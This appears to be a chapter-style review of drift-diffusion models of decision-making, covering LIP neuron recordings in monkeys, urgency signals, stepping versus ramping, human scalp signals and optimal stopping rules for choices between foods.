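Cues on a screen let the experimenter see the accumulated evidence, but they also make the task easier than judging moving dots. If the firing of LIP neurons represents x(t), electrode recordings can show how the evidence builds up during a dot trial and how much has accumulated when the monkey stops.

### Ramps that end at the same firing rate

Michael Shadlen's laboratory published the best-known recordings in 2002. They cover 54 LIP neurons in monkeys B and N. Drugowitsch and colleagues later used the same monkeys' behaviour to infer the cost of watching. Each neuron fired before eye movements to one part of the visual field, called its response field. The experimenters put one target there and the other on the opposite side, and showed the dots in the centre.

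When the monkey correctly chose the target in the response field, the neuron's average firing rate rose during the decision, by 21.5 spikes per second each second when the dots had no overall direction and by 88.8 at the highest motion strength. About 50 milliseconds before the eyes moved, the rate was close to 69 spikes per second whatever the motion strength.

Sorting the trials by response time shows the same thing more clearly. From 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared until 100 milliseconds before the eye movement, the firing rate rose with a slope of 64 spikes per second per second on trials that lasted about 500 milliseconds, and 26 on trials that lasted about 900. The total rise was therefore about 13 spikes per second over 0.2 seconds on the short trials and 16 over 0.6 seconds on the long ones. Fast and slow decisions ended after a similar rise, as expected if the monkey decides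 when firing reaches a fixed level.

Errors also fit this account. When the monkey wrongly chose the target in the response field, the firing rate rose more slowly than on correct trials, and the decision took longer. Among trials with the same motion strength, the firing rate rose more steeply on those with faster decisions.

### The urgency signal

A fixed final firing rate does not imply a flat boundary on the evidence, because LIP firing also contains the urgency signal. This signal shows up on trials where the dots have no overall direction. In the DDM, the average of x over all such trials stays at zero, so if the average firing rate still rises, something other than evidence is causing the rise.

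Churchland, Kiani and Shadlen measured this rise in 70 LIP neurons in *Decision-making with multiple alternatives*. Their two monkeys chose between two directions of motion on some trials and four on others. When there was no overall motion, the average firing rate rose on both kinds of trial, even though the monkeys chose all the targets about equally often.

A rising urgency signal u(t) reduces the evidence needed to reach a fixed final firing rate R. If firing starts at r0, the evidence needed is (R − r0) − u(t). Churchland and colleagues estimated the size of this reduction from the neurons they recorded. All quantities except time are in spikes per second.

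| | Two choices | Four choices |
|---|---|---|
| Total rise in firing, R − r0 | 48.6 | 54.7 |
| Final size of the urgency signal | 34.7 | 39.0 |
| Time it takes to reach half that size | 133 ms | 343 ms |
| Evidence needed at that time | 31.3 | 35.2 |
| Evidence needed very late in the trial | 13.9 | 15.7 |

With two choices, the evidence needed to decide falls by about 70%, and half of that drop comes in the first 133 milliseconds. With four choices, it falls by a similar share but more slowly, and the monkeys need more evidence at the start because firing starts lower and ends at almost the same rate. A given increase in motion strength steepens the rise in firing by about the same amount in both tasks, so the difference lies in the stopping rule and not in how LIP registers the evidence.

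Churchland and colleagues attribute the strong urgency signal to their mixture of motion strengths, which was easier than in earlier experiments and let monkeys choosing between two directions hurry without making many mistakes. This explains why the boundary should be lower, but not why it should fall by 70% during a decision. Malhotra and colleagues estimated that lost time alone justifies almost no fall for the mixture Palmer and colleagues used. If the same is true here, either watching longer had some disadvantage besides lost time, or the monkeys lowered their boundary too far.

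Monkeys also adjust the urgency signal when they have to hurry. *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP* describes recordings from 70 neurons in two monkeys, 35 under conditions that favoured speed and 35 under conditions that favoured accuracy. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* (O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues, 2018) reviews the results. Under speed pressure, firing started at a higher rate and the urgency signal rose more steeply, but the firing rate before the eye movement was the same. A model that took both changes directly from the recordings, and kept every other parameter the same in the two conditions, fitted the monkeys' choices and response times well.

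This matters for the dispute over fixed boundaries because the fall in the boundary came from the neural recordings and was not a free parameter in the fit. O'Connell and colleagues also ask what could cause drift variability in the brain. The obvious candidate is a random bias in MT neurons that lasts for a whole trial, but fluctuations in MT are weakly correlated over time and fade within about 100 milliseconds. Drift variability remains possible because the connections from MT to the accumulator could vary in strength from trial to trial, but it has less neural support than urgency.

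They also object that the falling-boundary models in the refitting by Hawkins and colleagues either carried extra parameters, which BIC penalises, or had to omit features that explain fast errors. A later study used a simple boundary that fell in a straight line and kept drift variability, and BIC then favoured the falling boundary.

### Shapes with known weights of evidence

Dot experiments cannot show whether LIP neurons add up log-likelihood ratios, because nobody knows the log-likelihood ratio of the dots on a given trial. *A Neural Implementation of Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Kira, Yang and Shadlen, 2015) used shapes instead. A new shape replaced the last one every 250 milliseconds until the monkey looked at one of two targets. Four of the eight shapes were more common when one target carried the reward, and four were more common when the other target did, so each shape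 had a known log-likelihood ratio.

This task meets the main conditions of Wald's theorem. The shapes are independent and come from the same two distributions on every trial, so a long trial does not indicate a hard one. If the penalty for each second is the same, the best boundaries on the sum of the log-likelihood ratios are flat.

The monkeys combined the evidence almost correctly. An ideal observer who saw only one shape would be right 63% of the time. Monkey E was right on 85% of trials after an average of 5.7 shapes, and monkey J on 80% after 2.4. Their choices agreed with the sum of the evidence on 90% and 97% of trials. Kira and colleagues also estimated the weight that each monkey gave to each shape. These weights had the right sign for all eight shapes and correlated with the true weights at 0.98 and 0.93.

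In 67 LIP neurons, the firing rate was roughly proportional to the accumulated log-likelihood ratio. It rose after shapes that favoured the target in the response field and fell after shapes that favoured the other target, and shapes with greater weight changed it more. The first shape still affected the rate after four or five more had appeared. When the monkey chose the target in the response field, firing converged on about 50 spikes per second on both correct and error trials. This suggests that the monkeys made some mistakes because the neurons had represented the evidence inaccurately, not because the monkeys had stopped at a lower firing rate.

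Late shapes seemed to influence the choice more than early ones. A leak in the accumulator could produce this pattern, but so could sorting trials by length. A trial lasts long only if the early shapes happened to move the firing rate less than usual, so sorting makes early evidence look weak even without a leak. A race model with two leak-free accumulators reproduced the pattern. Kira and colleagues took most of this model's parameters from the recordings and fitted only two to behaviour: the noise in the response to each shape and the variability of the delay before the eye movement.

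The monkeys' stopping rules were further from Wald's. On average, the accumulated evidence at the end of a decision was similar whether the monkey had used few shapes or many, so the monkeys were not simply watching for a random length of time. But in monkey E, firing also contained an urgency signal, and slow decisions were less accurate. All trials were equally hard, so variation in difficulty cannot justify this drop in accuracy. Accepting it was a mistake unless watching became more tiresome as the trial went on.

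The monkeys earned 86% and 92% of the highest possible reward rate. These figures are weak evidence of the boundary's height, because the reward rate changes little with height near its peak. Kira and colleagues doubt that the monkeys were trying to maximise the reward rate, since monkeys seem averse to deliberation itself.

Monkey J was the one exception to the neural result, because firing followed the evidence only when the red target, not the green one, was in the response field. Kira and colleagues attribute this to how they trained the animal. LIP neurons can evidently represent the running sum, but whether they do depends on how the animal learned the task.

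### Steps or ramps

All the ramps described so far are averages over many trials. Suppose that on each trial a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second, then jumps to 40 at an unpredictable moment and stays there. The average rises smoothly from 20 to 40, although the neuron never ramped. Its firing would indicate that the animal had decided, but not how the evidence built up.

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, compared a ramping model with a stepping model in 40 LIP neurons whose average firing rates ramped. In the ramping model, the firing rate drifts and diffuses towards an upper boundary. In the stepping model, it makes one jump, up or down, and motion strength affects the jump's timing and direction. Both models generate spikes as a Poisson process at the current rate, and the researchers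 fitted both to the spikes without using the monkeys' choices.

The stepping model scored better than the ramping model for 31 of the 40 neurons on the deviance information criterion, which penalises flexible models. Counting a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence, the evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6. The stepping model also explained 40% of the variation in the variance of the responses, while the ramping model predicted the variance worse than a constant would have. The inferred steps predicted the monkey's choice better than spike counts did.

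Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, replied that steps in firing rate cannot explain other recordings. If neurons jumped together when the decision ended, averages aligned to the eye movement would show a sharp jump, but in tasks where the monkey answers when ready, firing rises long before the movement. If each neuron jumped once at its own time, then in a task that shows a sequence of shapes, later shapes would have less effect than earlier ones, because more neurons would already have jumped. Instead, firing went up and down several times in a single trial, by graded amounts.

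Shadlen and colleagues also argued that the comparison was unfair to ramping. In the main data, the experimenters chose how long the dots lasted, between half a second and a second, and the monkey's accuracy did not improve with longer viewing. The monkey probably used only 70 to 310 milliseconds of the motion, perhaps starting at a different moment on each trial. The stepping model could place its jump at any time, but the ramping model had to start at the same time on every trial, so it would fit badly even if the neurons did ramp. Latimer and colleagues had also analysed 16 neurons from the 2002 recordings, where the monkeys chose when to answer. According to Shadlen and colleagues, the average activity of only 10 of these neurons ramped in the usual way, and the model comparison favoured diffusion for 4 of those 10.

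*Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* dropped the assumption that spikes follow a Poisson process and again found that more neurons fitted stepping than ramping. It concluded that both patterns occur.

Finding that single neurons step would not refute the DDM, however. Latimer and colleagues point out that if neurons step at different times on the same trial, the activity of the whole population can still ramp. The number of neurons that had stepped could then represent x. The result would count against the DDM only if the whole population stepped together, and testing this requires recording from many neurons at once.

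### Many neurons on a single trial

Steinemann and colleagues made such recordings in two monkeys, with probes that picked up as many as 203 LIP neurons at once. They reduced the neurons' activity to one number at each moment by taking a weighted sum. They chose the weights in three ways: to approximate a ramp on each trial, to capture as much of the variation in activity as possible, or to average only the neurons whose response fields contained the target on one side. The three signals looked nearly the same on individual trials. The neurons used in the third method made up about 15% of those recorded, but they dominated the signal.

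They then compared the signal with the statistics of a diffusion. If noise accumulates without a boundary, its variance grows in proportion to time, and the correlation between its values at times s and t, where s is earlier, is √(s/t). For example, values 100 and 400 milliseconds into the accumulation should have a correlation of 0.5, and values at 300 and 400 milliseconds a correlation of 0.87. After they corrected for noise that does not come from diffusion, the signal's correlations followed this pattern closely. Its variance also grew, but more slowly later on, as expected if trials stop at an upper boundary.

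These two tests cannot exclude a step. A signal that jumps once, up or down with equal probability, at a time uniformly distributed over the interval would pass both. The chance that it has jumped by time s is proportional to s, so its variance grows in proportion to time and its correlations are also √(s/t). The two kinds of signal differ in their paths on each trial. The recorded signals wandered and gradually spread apart, which a signal with a single jump would not do.

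The signal also contained the information needed for the decision. A decoder, a statistical rule that predicts the monkey's choice from the spikes, did as well on the recordings as a similar decoder did on simulated data from a DDM fitted to the monkeys' behaviour. A decoder trained on activity 450 milliseconds after the dots appeared worked almost as well at other times, so the same weighted sum of activity represents the evidence throughout. This fits the theory for mixed motion strengths, in which the best policy depends only on x and the elapsed time. Steinemann and colleagues also found the urgency signal in these recordings, so LIP carries information about both x and the elapsed time.

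A separate group of LIP neurons, whose response fields covered the dots, responded to the direction of motion. They appear to represent the momentary evidence rather than its sum.

### Whether the decision needs LIP

A signal can track the evidence without contributing to the decision. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues silenced LIP with a drug while monkeys judged moving dots, and the monkeys performed about as well as before. If LIP were the only place where the brain adds up the evidence, they should have done much worse.

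By contrast, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, found that electrically stimulating LIP made monkeys slightly more likely to choose the target in the stimulated neurons' response fields, so other parts of the brain can use signals from LIP.

The two results are compatible if several areas hold copies of the accumulated evidence. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex and the superior colliculus also change their activity during these decisions, so they may take over when LIP is silenced, while extra activity in LIP still influences them. The inactivation result therefore weakens the claim that LIP accumulates the evidence, but not the claim that the brain does. The second claim matters more for optimality, and recordings from LIP can still reflect the accumulated evidence even if the accumulation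 happens elsewhere.

### Ending the decision

Something also has to detect that the evidence has reached the boundary. LIP neurons ramp towards a common level, but this doesn't show that LIP applies the threshold. In 2023 Gabriel Stine, Shadlen and colleagues recorded simultaneously from LIP and the superior colliculus. On single trials, LIP activity looked like a diffusion, while the colliculus fired in bursts. When they inactivated part of the colliculus, the monkeys took longer to decide and the build-up in LIP lasted longer. They concluded that the colliculus detects when the evidence in LIP is sufficient and ends the decision.

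In the usual task, a monkey uses one eye movement to report both that it has decided and what it has decided. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) separated the two reports in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*. Two monkeys watched moving dots and looked at a blue target when they had decided. The target was the same for both directions of motion, and looking at it made the dots disappear. The monkeys then followed a moving point back to the centre and reported the direction by looking at one of two red targets.

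A monkey could in principle do this task by looking at the blue target after a set time and then reporting whichever direction had more evidence, like the fixed-time observer compared with Wald's test earlier. A model with such a deadline described both monkeys' behaviour substantially worse than a DDM with falling boundaries. So did a model in which a separate accumulator set the stopping time from the strength of the motion, ignoring its direction. The monkeys stopped because of the same evidence that determined their choice, as Wald's rule requires.

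Over 31 sessions, So and colleagues recorded 3,566 LIP neurons and trained one decoder to predict the choice (the "what" signal) and another to predict when the first eye movement was about to happen (the "when" signal). The two decoders weighted the neurons in almost unrelated ways. Of the neurons that contributed to either decoder, only 14% in one monkey and 27% in the other contributed to both. Yet random variation in the "what" signal predicted later variation in the "when" signal, starting 200 to 300 milliseconds after the dots appeared, and the link grew stronger as the decision went on.

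One group of neurons therefore seems to pass the state of the evidence to another, which triggers the response. So and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the two signals doesn't prove this, because they didn't manipulate either group. They suggest that the threshold signal in the colliculus may allow this transfer, and that simultaneous recordings in both areas could test the idea.

### Matching neurons to the parts of the model

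In 2019 the neuroscientist Jeffrey Schall questioned whether neurons correspond to the parameters of accumulator models as neatly as researchers often assume. The LIP recordings illustrate this difficulty well.

The boundary corresponds to the total rise in firing rate minus the urgency signal, and this difference can be interpreted only relative to the effect of each piece of evidence. The firing rate at the end of the decision does not measure the boundary, because it stays the same when monkeys have to hurry, although they then need less evidence. In the experiment with shapes, firing reached about 50 spikes per second in both monkeys, but it started at 20 in monkey E and 30 in monkey J. Monkey E's firing therefore had to rise about 1.5 times as far, and each shape changed it less relative to the noise.

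The recordings provide only limited evidence about optimality. They are most useful for testing whether the brain combines evidence correctly, because an experimenter who controls the weight of each shape can check whether firing follows the sum. They also help show how the decision boundary changes, because the urgency signal shows that the evidence needed falls with time. Whether it falls by the right amount depends on the costs that the animal faces, which firing rates do not reveal.

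Neither a good fit to behaviour nor the recordings can show whether the boundary is at the best height. A rise of 48.6 spikes per second might correspond to a belief of 75% in one animal and 95% in another, depending on how strongly evidence drives each animal's neurons.

### Scalp recordings in people

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in a healthy person's brain, but they can record electrical signals from the scalp. Two of these signals behave like accumulated evidence. One is the centroparietal positivity (CPP), a voltage over the top and back of the head that rises faster when the evidence is stronger and peaks when the person responds. It builds up even without movement. The other is beta-band activity (13 to 30 cycles per second) over the motor cortex. It drops on the side of the brain that controls the hand the person is about to use, and reaches a similar level before each response.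 O'Connell and colleagues report that such motor preparation signals also show urgency in people, which is evidence against the suggestion that urgency occurs only in trained monkeys.

Parés-Pujolràs, Geuzebroek and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual glimpses are locally accumulated and globally maintained at distinct processing levels*, tested what the two signals represent when evidence comes in pieces. In two experiments, with 22 and 21 participants, people saw one or two short pulses of moving dots. When there were two, the dots moved at random in the gap between them. Both pulses went in the same direction, but one could be stronger than the other. Participants answered only after a later cue.

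The beta signal behaved like x(t). It moved towards the correct response during the first pulse, kept its level through the gap and changed again with the second pulse. The CPP rose during each pulse and fell back to its starting level between them, and its second peak was only 52% as high as the first in one experiment and 58% in the other. The CPP therefore seems to represent the evidence each pulse added, not the total. These two quantities are hard to tell apart in tasks with continuous motion, which have only one long pulse, so a signal that looks like accumulated evidence in such a task may turn out to be something else in another.

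The length of the gap between pulses had no consistent effect on accuracy, so participants did not seem to forget the first pulse. But they were more accurate when the stronger pulse came first, although the total evidence was the same. They also did worse than a perfect accumulator. For example, someone who answers 70% of trials correctly after one pulse should reach about 77% by adding up two equal pulses perfectly.

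Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues explain both results with a boundary at the motor level. If the first pulse takes the evidence to the boundary, the person has already decided and ignores the second pulse. If it falls short, the second pulse counts only until the total reaches the boundary. On this account, people add up the evidence correctly but stop too soon, and stopping early doesn't let them answer sooner because they have to wait for the cue. As with monkeys B and N, who often answered before they could receive a reward, stopping early can be optimal only if accumulating evidence carries a penalty of its own.

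## Choices between foods

A judgement about moving dots has a right answer, and the penalty for an error is usually the same on every trial. Someone choosing between two lunches gets whatever the chosen lunch is worth to them, so a mistake loses them the difference in value. Researchers apply the DDM to such choices by making the drift rate proportional to that difference, which they often take from ratings participants gave beforehand.

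This makes it harder to see why the DDM should be optimal. It is slowest when the two values are close, whether both lunches are excellent or both are mediocre. But taking a long time to choose between two excellent lunches seems wasteful, since either would do. A race model chooses quickly between two excellent options, yet Tajima and colleagues point out that models based on relative value usually describe people's choices better. Either people choose wastefully, or they need to track only the difference in value.

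### Why the difference in value is enough

Tajima and colleagues worked out the best policy from the information available to the chooser. Suppose the values of the two options, v1 and v2, come independently from a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. The chooser knows this distribution but not the two values. Reading the menu or remembering earlier meals gives noisy evidence about each option, and the running totals follow

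dx1 = v1dt + dW1 and dx2 = v2dt + dW2

After t seconds, the best estimates of the two values are

e1 = (m + x1)/(1 + t) and e2 = (m + x2)/(1 + t)

Both estimates start at m and depend more and more on the evidence. The chooser receives the value of the option they choose, minus c for each second of thinking. The quality of the evidence is fixed, unlike in Woodford's model of food choice, where the brain can choose what to transmit.

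Bellman's equation now involves e1, e2 and the time, but the decision to stop depends only on the difference e1 − e2 and the time, which a DDM can handle. Suppose two people have been thinking for equally long, and one has estimates exactly 10 units higher for both options. That person can follow any plan the other could, will lose the same amount to time spent thinking, and will end up with exactly 10 units more whichever option the plan selects. So if it is best for one of them to keep thinking, it is best for both. On a graph with e1 on one axis and e2 on the other, the two boundaries are therefore straight lines parallel to the diagonal where the estimates are equal.

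The argument works because the estimates change in the same way whether they are high or low, and the penalty for each second of deliberation is the same whether the options are good or bad. A diner choosing between two excellent lunches will eat an excellent lunch either way, so more thinking can gain them only part of the difference in value between the two.

The difference between the estimates is (x1 − x2)/(1 + t), because m cancels. The chooser can therefore accumulate a single quantity, x = x1 − x2, which drifts at a rate of v1 − v2 with a noise variance of 2 per second. This process is a DDM with boundaries that depend on time.

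### Why the boundary falls, and falls faster when life is good

If the two estimates are still equal after t seconds, the true difference in value has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2/(1 + t). Learning the true values at that point would be worth 0.56/√(1 + t) on average, which is 0.56 at the start, 0.28 after three seconds and 0.19 after eight. In the dots task, an observer who is still at 50% would gain half a reward from learning the answer, however late it was. With foods, the gain shrinks because a long period of indecision suggests that the two values are close, so the choice matters little.

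This is in addition to the reason for falling boundaries in the dots task, which is that each further second changes the observer's mind less and less. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, studied the same problem and found a simple approximation for the boundary. The difference between the estimates moves with variance 2/(1 + t)² per second. While thinking is the best action, the gain from one more instant must equal its cost, so

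V″/(1 + t)² = c

where V is the expected payoff as a function of the difference. Its slope is zero when the estimates are equal and must reach one half at the boundary, because raising the difference by 1 while keeping the average fixed makes the better option worth half a unit more. The boundary on the estimated difference is therefore about 1/(2c(1 + t)²), and the boundary on x is 1 + t times as high, about 1/(2c(1 + t)). This ignores the movement of the boundary itself, so it is accurate only late in a choice or when time is costly.

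If c is 0.1, for example, the chooser should stop after four seconds if x is about 1, an estimated difference of 0.2. After nine seconds, the chooser should stop if x is 0.5, an estimated difference of 0.05. The boundary on x eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. In the dots task with unknown motion strength, it falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t, because the reward for a correct answer does not shrink as the trial goes on.

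The average value m starts to matter when someone makes many choices in a limited time. As with the dots, the penalty for each second is then c + ρ, and the reward rate ρ rises with m. Suppose c is 0.1, ρ is 0.4, and each choice takes 2 seconds including the wait for the next one. Raising the value of every option by 1 adds about 0.5 to ρ, which doubles the penalty and halves the late boundary. Tajima and colleagues computed the exact boundaries for average values from −1 to 8 and found that they fell faster when the average was higher.

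This only partly supports the intuition about excellent lunches. People should decide quickly in places where the food is generally excellent, because a slow decision delays the next good choice. They should not hurry when an ordinary place happens to offer two unusually good options, since the next pair will probably be ordinary. The average quality of the food does not affect how quickly they should decide if the number of choices is fixed, or if they are rewarded only for identifying the better option.

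### A known or an unknown difference

The flat boundary of the simple DDM can also be optimal for choices between foods, but only with a strange prior. Fudenberg and colleagues show that it is the best rule for someone who knows exactly how much better one option is but not which one, which is Wald's problem with foods instead of directions of motion. If someone doesn't know the size of the difference and x is still near zero after a long time, they should conclude that the options are nearly equal and pick one.

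How long someone should think therefore depends on what they expect. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a pair of houses and a pair of lunches with the same difference in value. People should spend longer choosing between the houses, because house values vary more and a large difference was possible at the outset.

Slower choices between foods are often less accurate, where an accurate choice means picking the item the person rated higher. The explanation is the same as for moving dots. When a person chooses repeatedly between the same two items, accuracy falls with decision time only while the boundary on x is falling. Across many different pairs, accuracy can fall even if the boundary is flat.

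The best boundary on the estimated difference always falls, but Fudenberg and colleagues found that the best boundary on x need not fall the whole time. For a single pair, accuracy can therefore rise with decision time for a while. Across all the pairs a person meets, however, the optimal policy never makes slower choices more accurate on average, provided the person's prior is correct. This prediction is about one person's choices. Comparing people can give the opposite result, because someone more willing to spend time thinking will be both slower and more accurate than someone less willing.

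### Where the DDM stops being optimal

The argument about the two people 10 units apart fails if extra value matters less when the options are already good. Suppose the satisfaction from a meal of value v is tanh(v), which levels off at 1. Meals of value 0 and 0.5 then differ by 0.46 units of satisfaction, but meals of value 2 and 2.5 differ by only 0.02, so there is much less reason to think hard about the second pair. Tajima and colleagues computed the best policy for such a case and found that the boundaries move closer together as the estimated values rise. The chooser has to track both estimates, and the policy looks more like a race model than a DDM.

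They suggest that this may matter little in the laboratory, where snacks cover a narrow range of values over which satisfaction is nearly proportional to value. They did not calculate how much reward a DDM would lose outside that range.

The DDM can also be suboptimal because of how the values of two dishes, and the evidence about them, are related. The values may rise and fall together, for instance if a better cook is working that day. The evidence may be related too, if fresh produce in one dish suggests fresh produce in the other. Tajima and colleagues show that the DDM remains optimal if the noise in the evidence has the same pattern of variances and correlations as the values. Otherwise the boundaries on the estimates are still parallel, but in general no single running total gives the difference between the two estimates.

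The best weights on the evidence can change over time even without correlations. If m is zero and the evidence about the second option has four times the noise variance, the estimates are x1/(1 + t) and x2/(4 + t). After one second x1 should count 2.5 times as much as x2, but after eight seconds only 1.3 times as much. A DDM keeps their relative weight constant. If the two options are interchangeable, with equal variances and equally noisy evidence, the DDM is optimal even when the two correlations differ, because the chooser can learn about the difference without learning about the sum.

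### Three or more options

*Optimal policy for multi-alternative decisions* (Tajima, Drugowitsch and colleagues, 2019) extended the theory to any number of options. Adding the same amount to every estimate still doesn't change the best decision, so with three options the chooser needs to track two differences between estimates, rather than one. The best boundaries still fall over time, but they are now curved.

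The optimal boundary is curved because it changes smoothly from one stopping rule to another. If all three options seem equally good, the chooser should stop when the leading option is far enough ahead of the average of the other two. If two are good and one is poor, the chooser should stop when the leader is far enough ahead of the runner-up, because the poor option is unlikely to be the best.

No simple circuit computes these curves exactly, but Tajima and colleagues designed one that approximates them. Each option has its own accumulator with a fixed threshold, as in a race model. The circuit also adjusts all the accumulators together so that their overall activity follows an urgency signal that rises with time. When they tuned its three parameters for reward, the circuit reached 98% of the best possible reward rate with three options and 95% with four. Removing the joint adjustment lowered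 the reward much more than removing the urgency signal. As with flat boundaries in the two-choice tasks, leaving out the fall over time reduces the reward only slightly.

The tuned circuit also reproduces features of real neurons and choices that the researchers did not build in. Its activity starts lower when there are more options, as Churchland and colleagues found in LIP. Its response times grow with the logarithm of the number of options, as human response times do (Hick's law).

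People's choices between several options can also look irrational. For example, they find it harder to pick the better of two good options when the value of a third, worse option rises. The circuit reproduced this effect when Tajima and colleagues divided each accumulator's activity by the total and then added noise. A more valuable third option increases the total, which shrinks the gap between the other two while the noise stays the same size. A circuit built for good decisions can therefore produce the effect, but this does not make the effect optimal, because without the added noise the division does no harm and isn't needed.

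### Where people look

People choosing between two snacks usually look back and forth between them, and they tend to choose the one they looked at longer. Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch (2021) asked in *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* whether the best policy would do the same. They assumed that people get more precise evidence about the item they are looking at, that the total amount of information per second is fixed, and that each switch of gaze carries a penalty. Without that penalty, the best policy would be to alternate continuously. Fudenberg and colleagues similarly found that someone who can divide attention freely should always divide it equally.

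Attention makes the evidence about the two items unequally noisy, so the DDM is no longer optimal. At each moment the person can choose an item, keep looking at the same one, or switch to the other. The best policy depends on the difference between the items' estimated values, the time spent looking at each item, and which one the person is looking at now.

The preference for the item that people look at longer comes from the prior. Suppose two snacks are both worth 5, and the chooser gets evidence only about the snack they are looking at. Their prior has a mean of zero and as much weight as one second of evidence. After three seconds on one snack and one second on the other, the average estimates are 5 × 3/4 = 3.75 and 5 × 1/2 = 2.5. The first snack seems better because its estimate has moved further from the prior mean. If the prior mean were 5, both estimates would average 5 and the preference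 would vanish.

The bias is therefore optimal only for someone who expects the items to be worse than they are. Jang and colleagues defend the prior by pointing out that the 39 people in the experiment they modelled had first rated snacks from −10 to 10, including some they disliked. The experimenters then left the disliked snacks out of the choices between pairs. The same reasoning predicts that people choosing between unpleasant items will prefer the one they looked at less, as another experiment had found. But some studies have found the usual bias when people had seen only pleasant items, which is harder to explain with a prior mean of zero.

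People and the simulated optimal policy both switched attention more often when the items' values were close, favoured the item they looked at last, and made a short first fixation followed by a longer second one. Jang and colleagues also predicted that the bias would be stronger for more valuable pairs and weaker in slow choices, where looking times have had time to even out. Both patterns appeared in the human data, although the effect of response time was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for total value.

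This is evidence for the qualitative account more than for optimality. Jang and colleagues chose the model's parameters to best reproduce the patterns in the data, and human response times fell in a straight line as the difference in value grew, while the simulated ones followed a curve. A simpler model, the attentional DDM, discounts the value of whatever the person isn't looking at and makes similar predictions, though it earned less reward than the optimal policy when both received evidence of equal quality. In the best match to human behaviour, nearly all the information came from the item being looked at, but simulated rewards were highest when the information came equally from both items. If that estimate is right, the limit on attention is a handicap rather than a useful way of focusing.

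### How the theory has fared

Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, compared how well four versions of the DDM explained choices between two foods under high and low time pressure. A version with seven parameters accounted accurately for choices and response times in both conditions.

Participants in that experiment sometimes took surprisingly long to choose between two foods they liked. Tajima and colleagues argue that this was not a mistake. The number of choices was fixed, and the reward was one item drawn at random from those the person had chosen, so choosing faster did not bring the next reward sooner. An experiment like this provides little evidence about whether people can stop deliberating at the right time when time matters.

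Oud and colleagues (2016) gave people a reason to hurry and concluded that they had been choosing too slowly. In the experiment closest to the theory, participants chose the larger of two sets of twinkling dots and earned more for larger sets. Deadlines tailored to each person raised their earnings, though the deadlines gave them no new information about the task. Bhui (2019) replied in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making* that the deadlines added only 15 cents to average earnings of $18.29. That is less than 1%, but people can lose this little even when their boundary is well above the best one. A deadline also cuts off only the slowest choices, so a better boundary may have added more than 15 cents.

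Bhui's own experiment controlled the values of the options, which is impossible with snacks. Twenty-three students judged displays of 100 dots in which one group moved left, another moved right and the rest moved at random. They earned money in proportion to the number of dots moving in the direction they chose. The size of each group came from a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 7, and the students knew this. The evidence for one direction therefore grew faster when the difference in payment was larger, as the theory assumes.

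Bhui compared a flat boundary, the approximately optimal boundary and a more flexible boundary of the same general shape. The approximately optimal boundary has no more parameters than the flat one, because the time it takes to halve is fixed at α²/σ0² seconds, where α² is the noise variance of the evidence about each option and σ0² is the variance of the values. A falling boundary fitted best for 21 of the 23 people, and for 16 of those 21 it was the approximately optimal one.

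All three models predicted the average response times and accuracy well. They differed on the slowest responses, which were faster than a flat boundary predicts. This also counts against drift variability as the explanation, since it produces a long tail of slow decisions, but Bhui did not fit a model that includes it. The experiment tests the shape of the boundary but not its height, because the cost of time was a free parameter. Each student made 200 choices however long they took, so the cost depended on how much they valued their time.

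Fudenberg and colleagues tested their boundary on the snack choices that Jang and colleagues later modelled. The approximately optimal boundary described more participants than either a flat boundary or an exponentially falling one. Fudenberg and colleagues had too few data to compare the exact optimal boundary with the exponential one.

The model could fail these tests only because its cost per second is constant. In an earlier version of their work, *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki proved that if the cost can change arbitrarily over time, any boundary is optimal for some cost function. The proof finds that function by working backwards in time, much as Drugowitsch and colleagues did with the monkeys' behaviour, and so confirms the suspicion about the cost functions inferred from that behaviour.

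A more basic question is whether a set of choices could come from any DDM, optimal or not. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the drift-diffusion model*, developed a statistical test for this. For one pair of options and noise σ = 1, let p(t) be the share of decisions at time t that favour the more popular option. If a DDM produced the data, its boundary must be

B(t) = ln(p(t)/(1 − p(t)))/(2μ)

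The average of x at the end of a decision must also equal μ times the mean decision time. Combining these facts gives

μ² = average of (2p − 1) ln(p/(1 − p)), divided by twice the mean decision time

In the example with μ = σ = B = 1, where decisions are 88% accurate and take 0.76 seconds on average, the two formulas give back a drift rate and a boundary of 1. Choices and mean times thus determine the whole model, and the test is whether it also predicts the full distribution of response times. With several foods, the boundary must also be the same for every pair, and the drift rates must add up, so that the drift rate for apple against crisps is the sum of those for apple against banana and banana against crisps.

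The researchers tried the test only on simulated data sets of 1,000 decisions. When they allowed only a simple trend in accuracy over time, the test wrongly rejected 6% of true DDMs, close to the intended 5%, and detected a quite different random process 98% of the time. When they allowed the trend to change twice, it wrongly rejected 11% and detected the other process only 28% of the time. A flexible boundary again makes a DDM hard to refute. The test also assumes that the drift rate is the same whenever a person sees the same pair, so it would not settle the dispute about drift variability.

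### When total value matters

If the cost per second is constant and satisfaction is proportional to value, response times should depend on the difference in value between the options, not on their total value. Steverson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards*, point to evidence that people decide faster when both options are better, but Bhui found no such effect in the task with two groups of dots.

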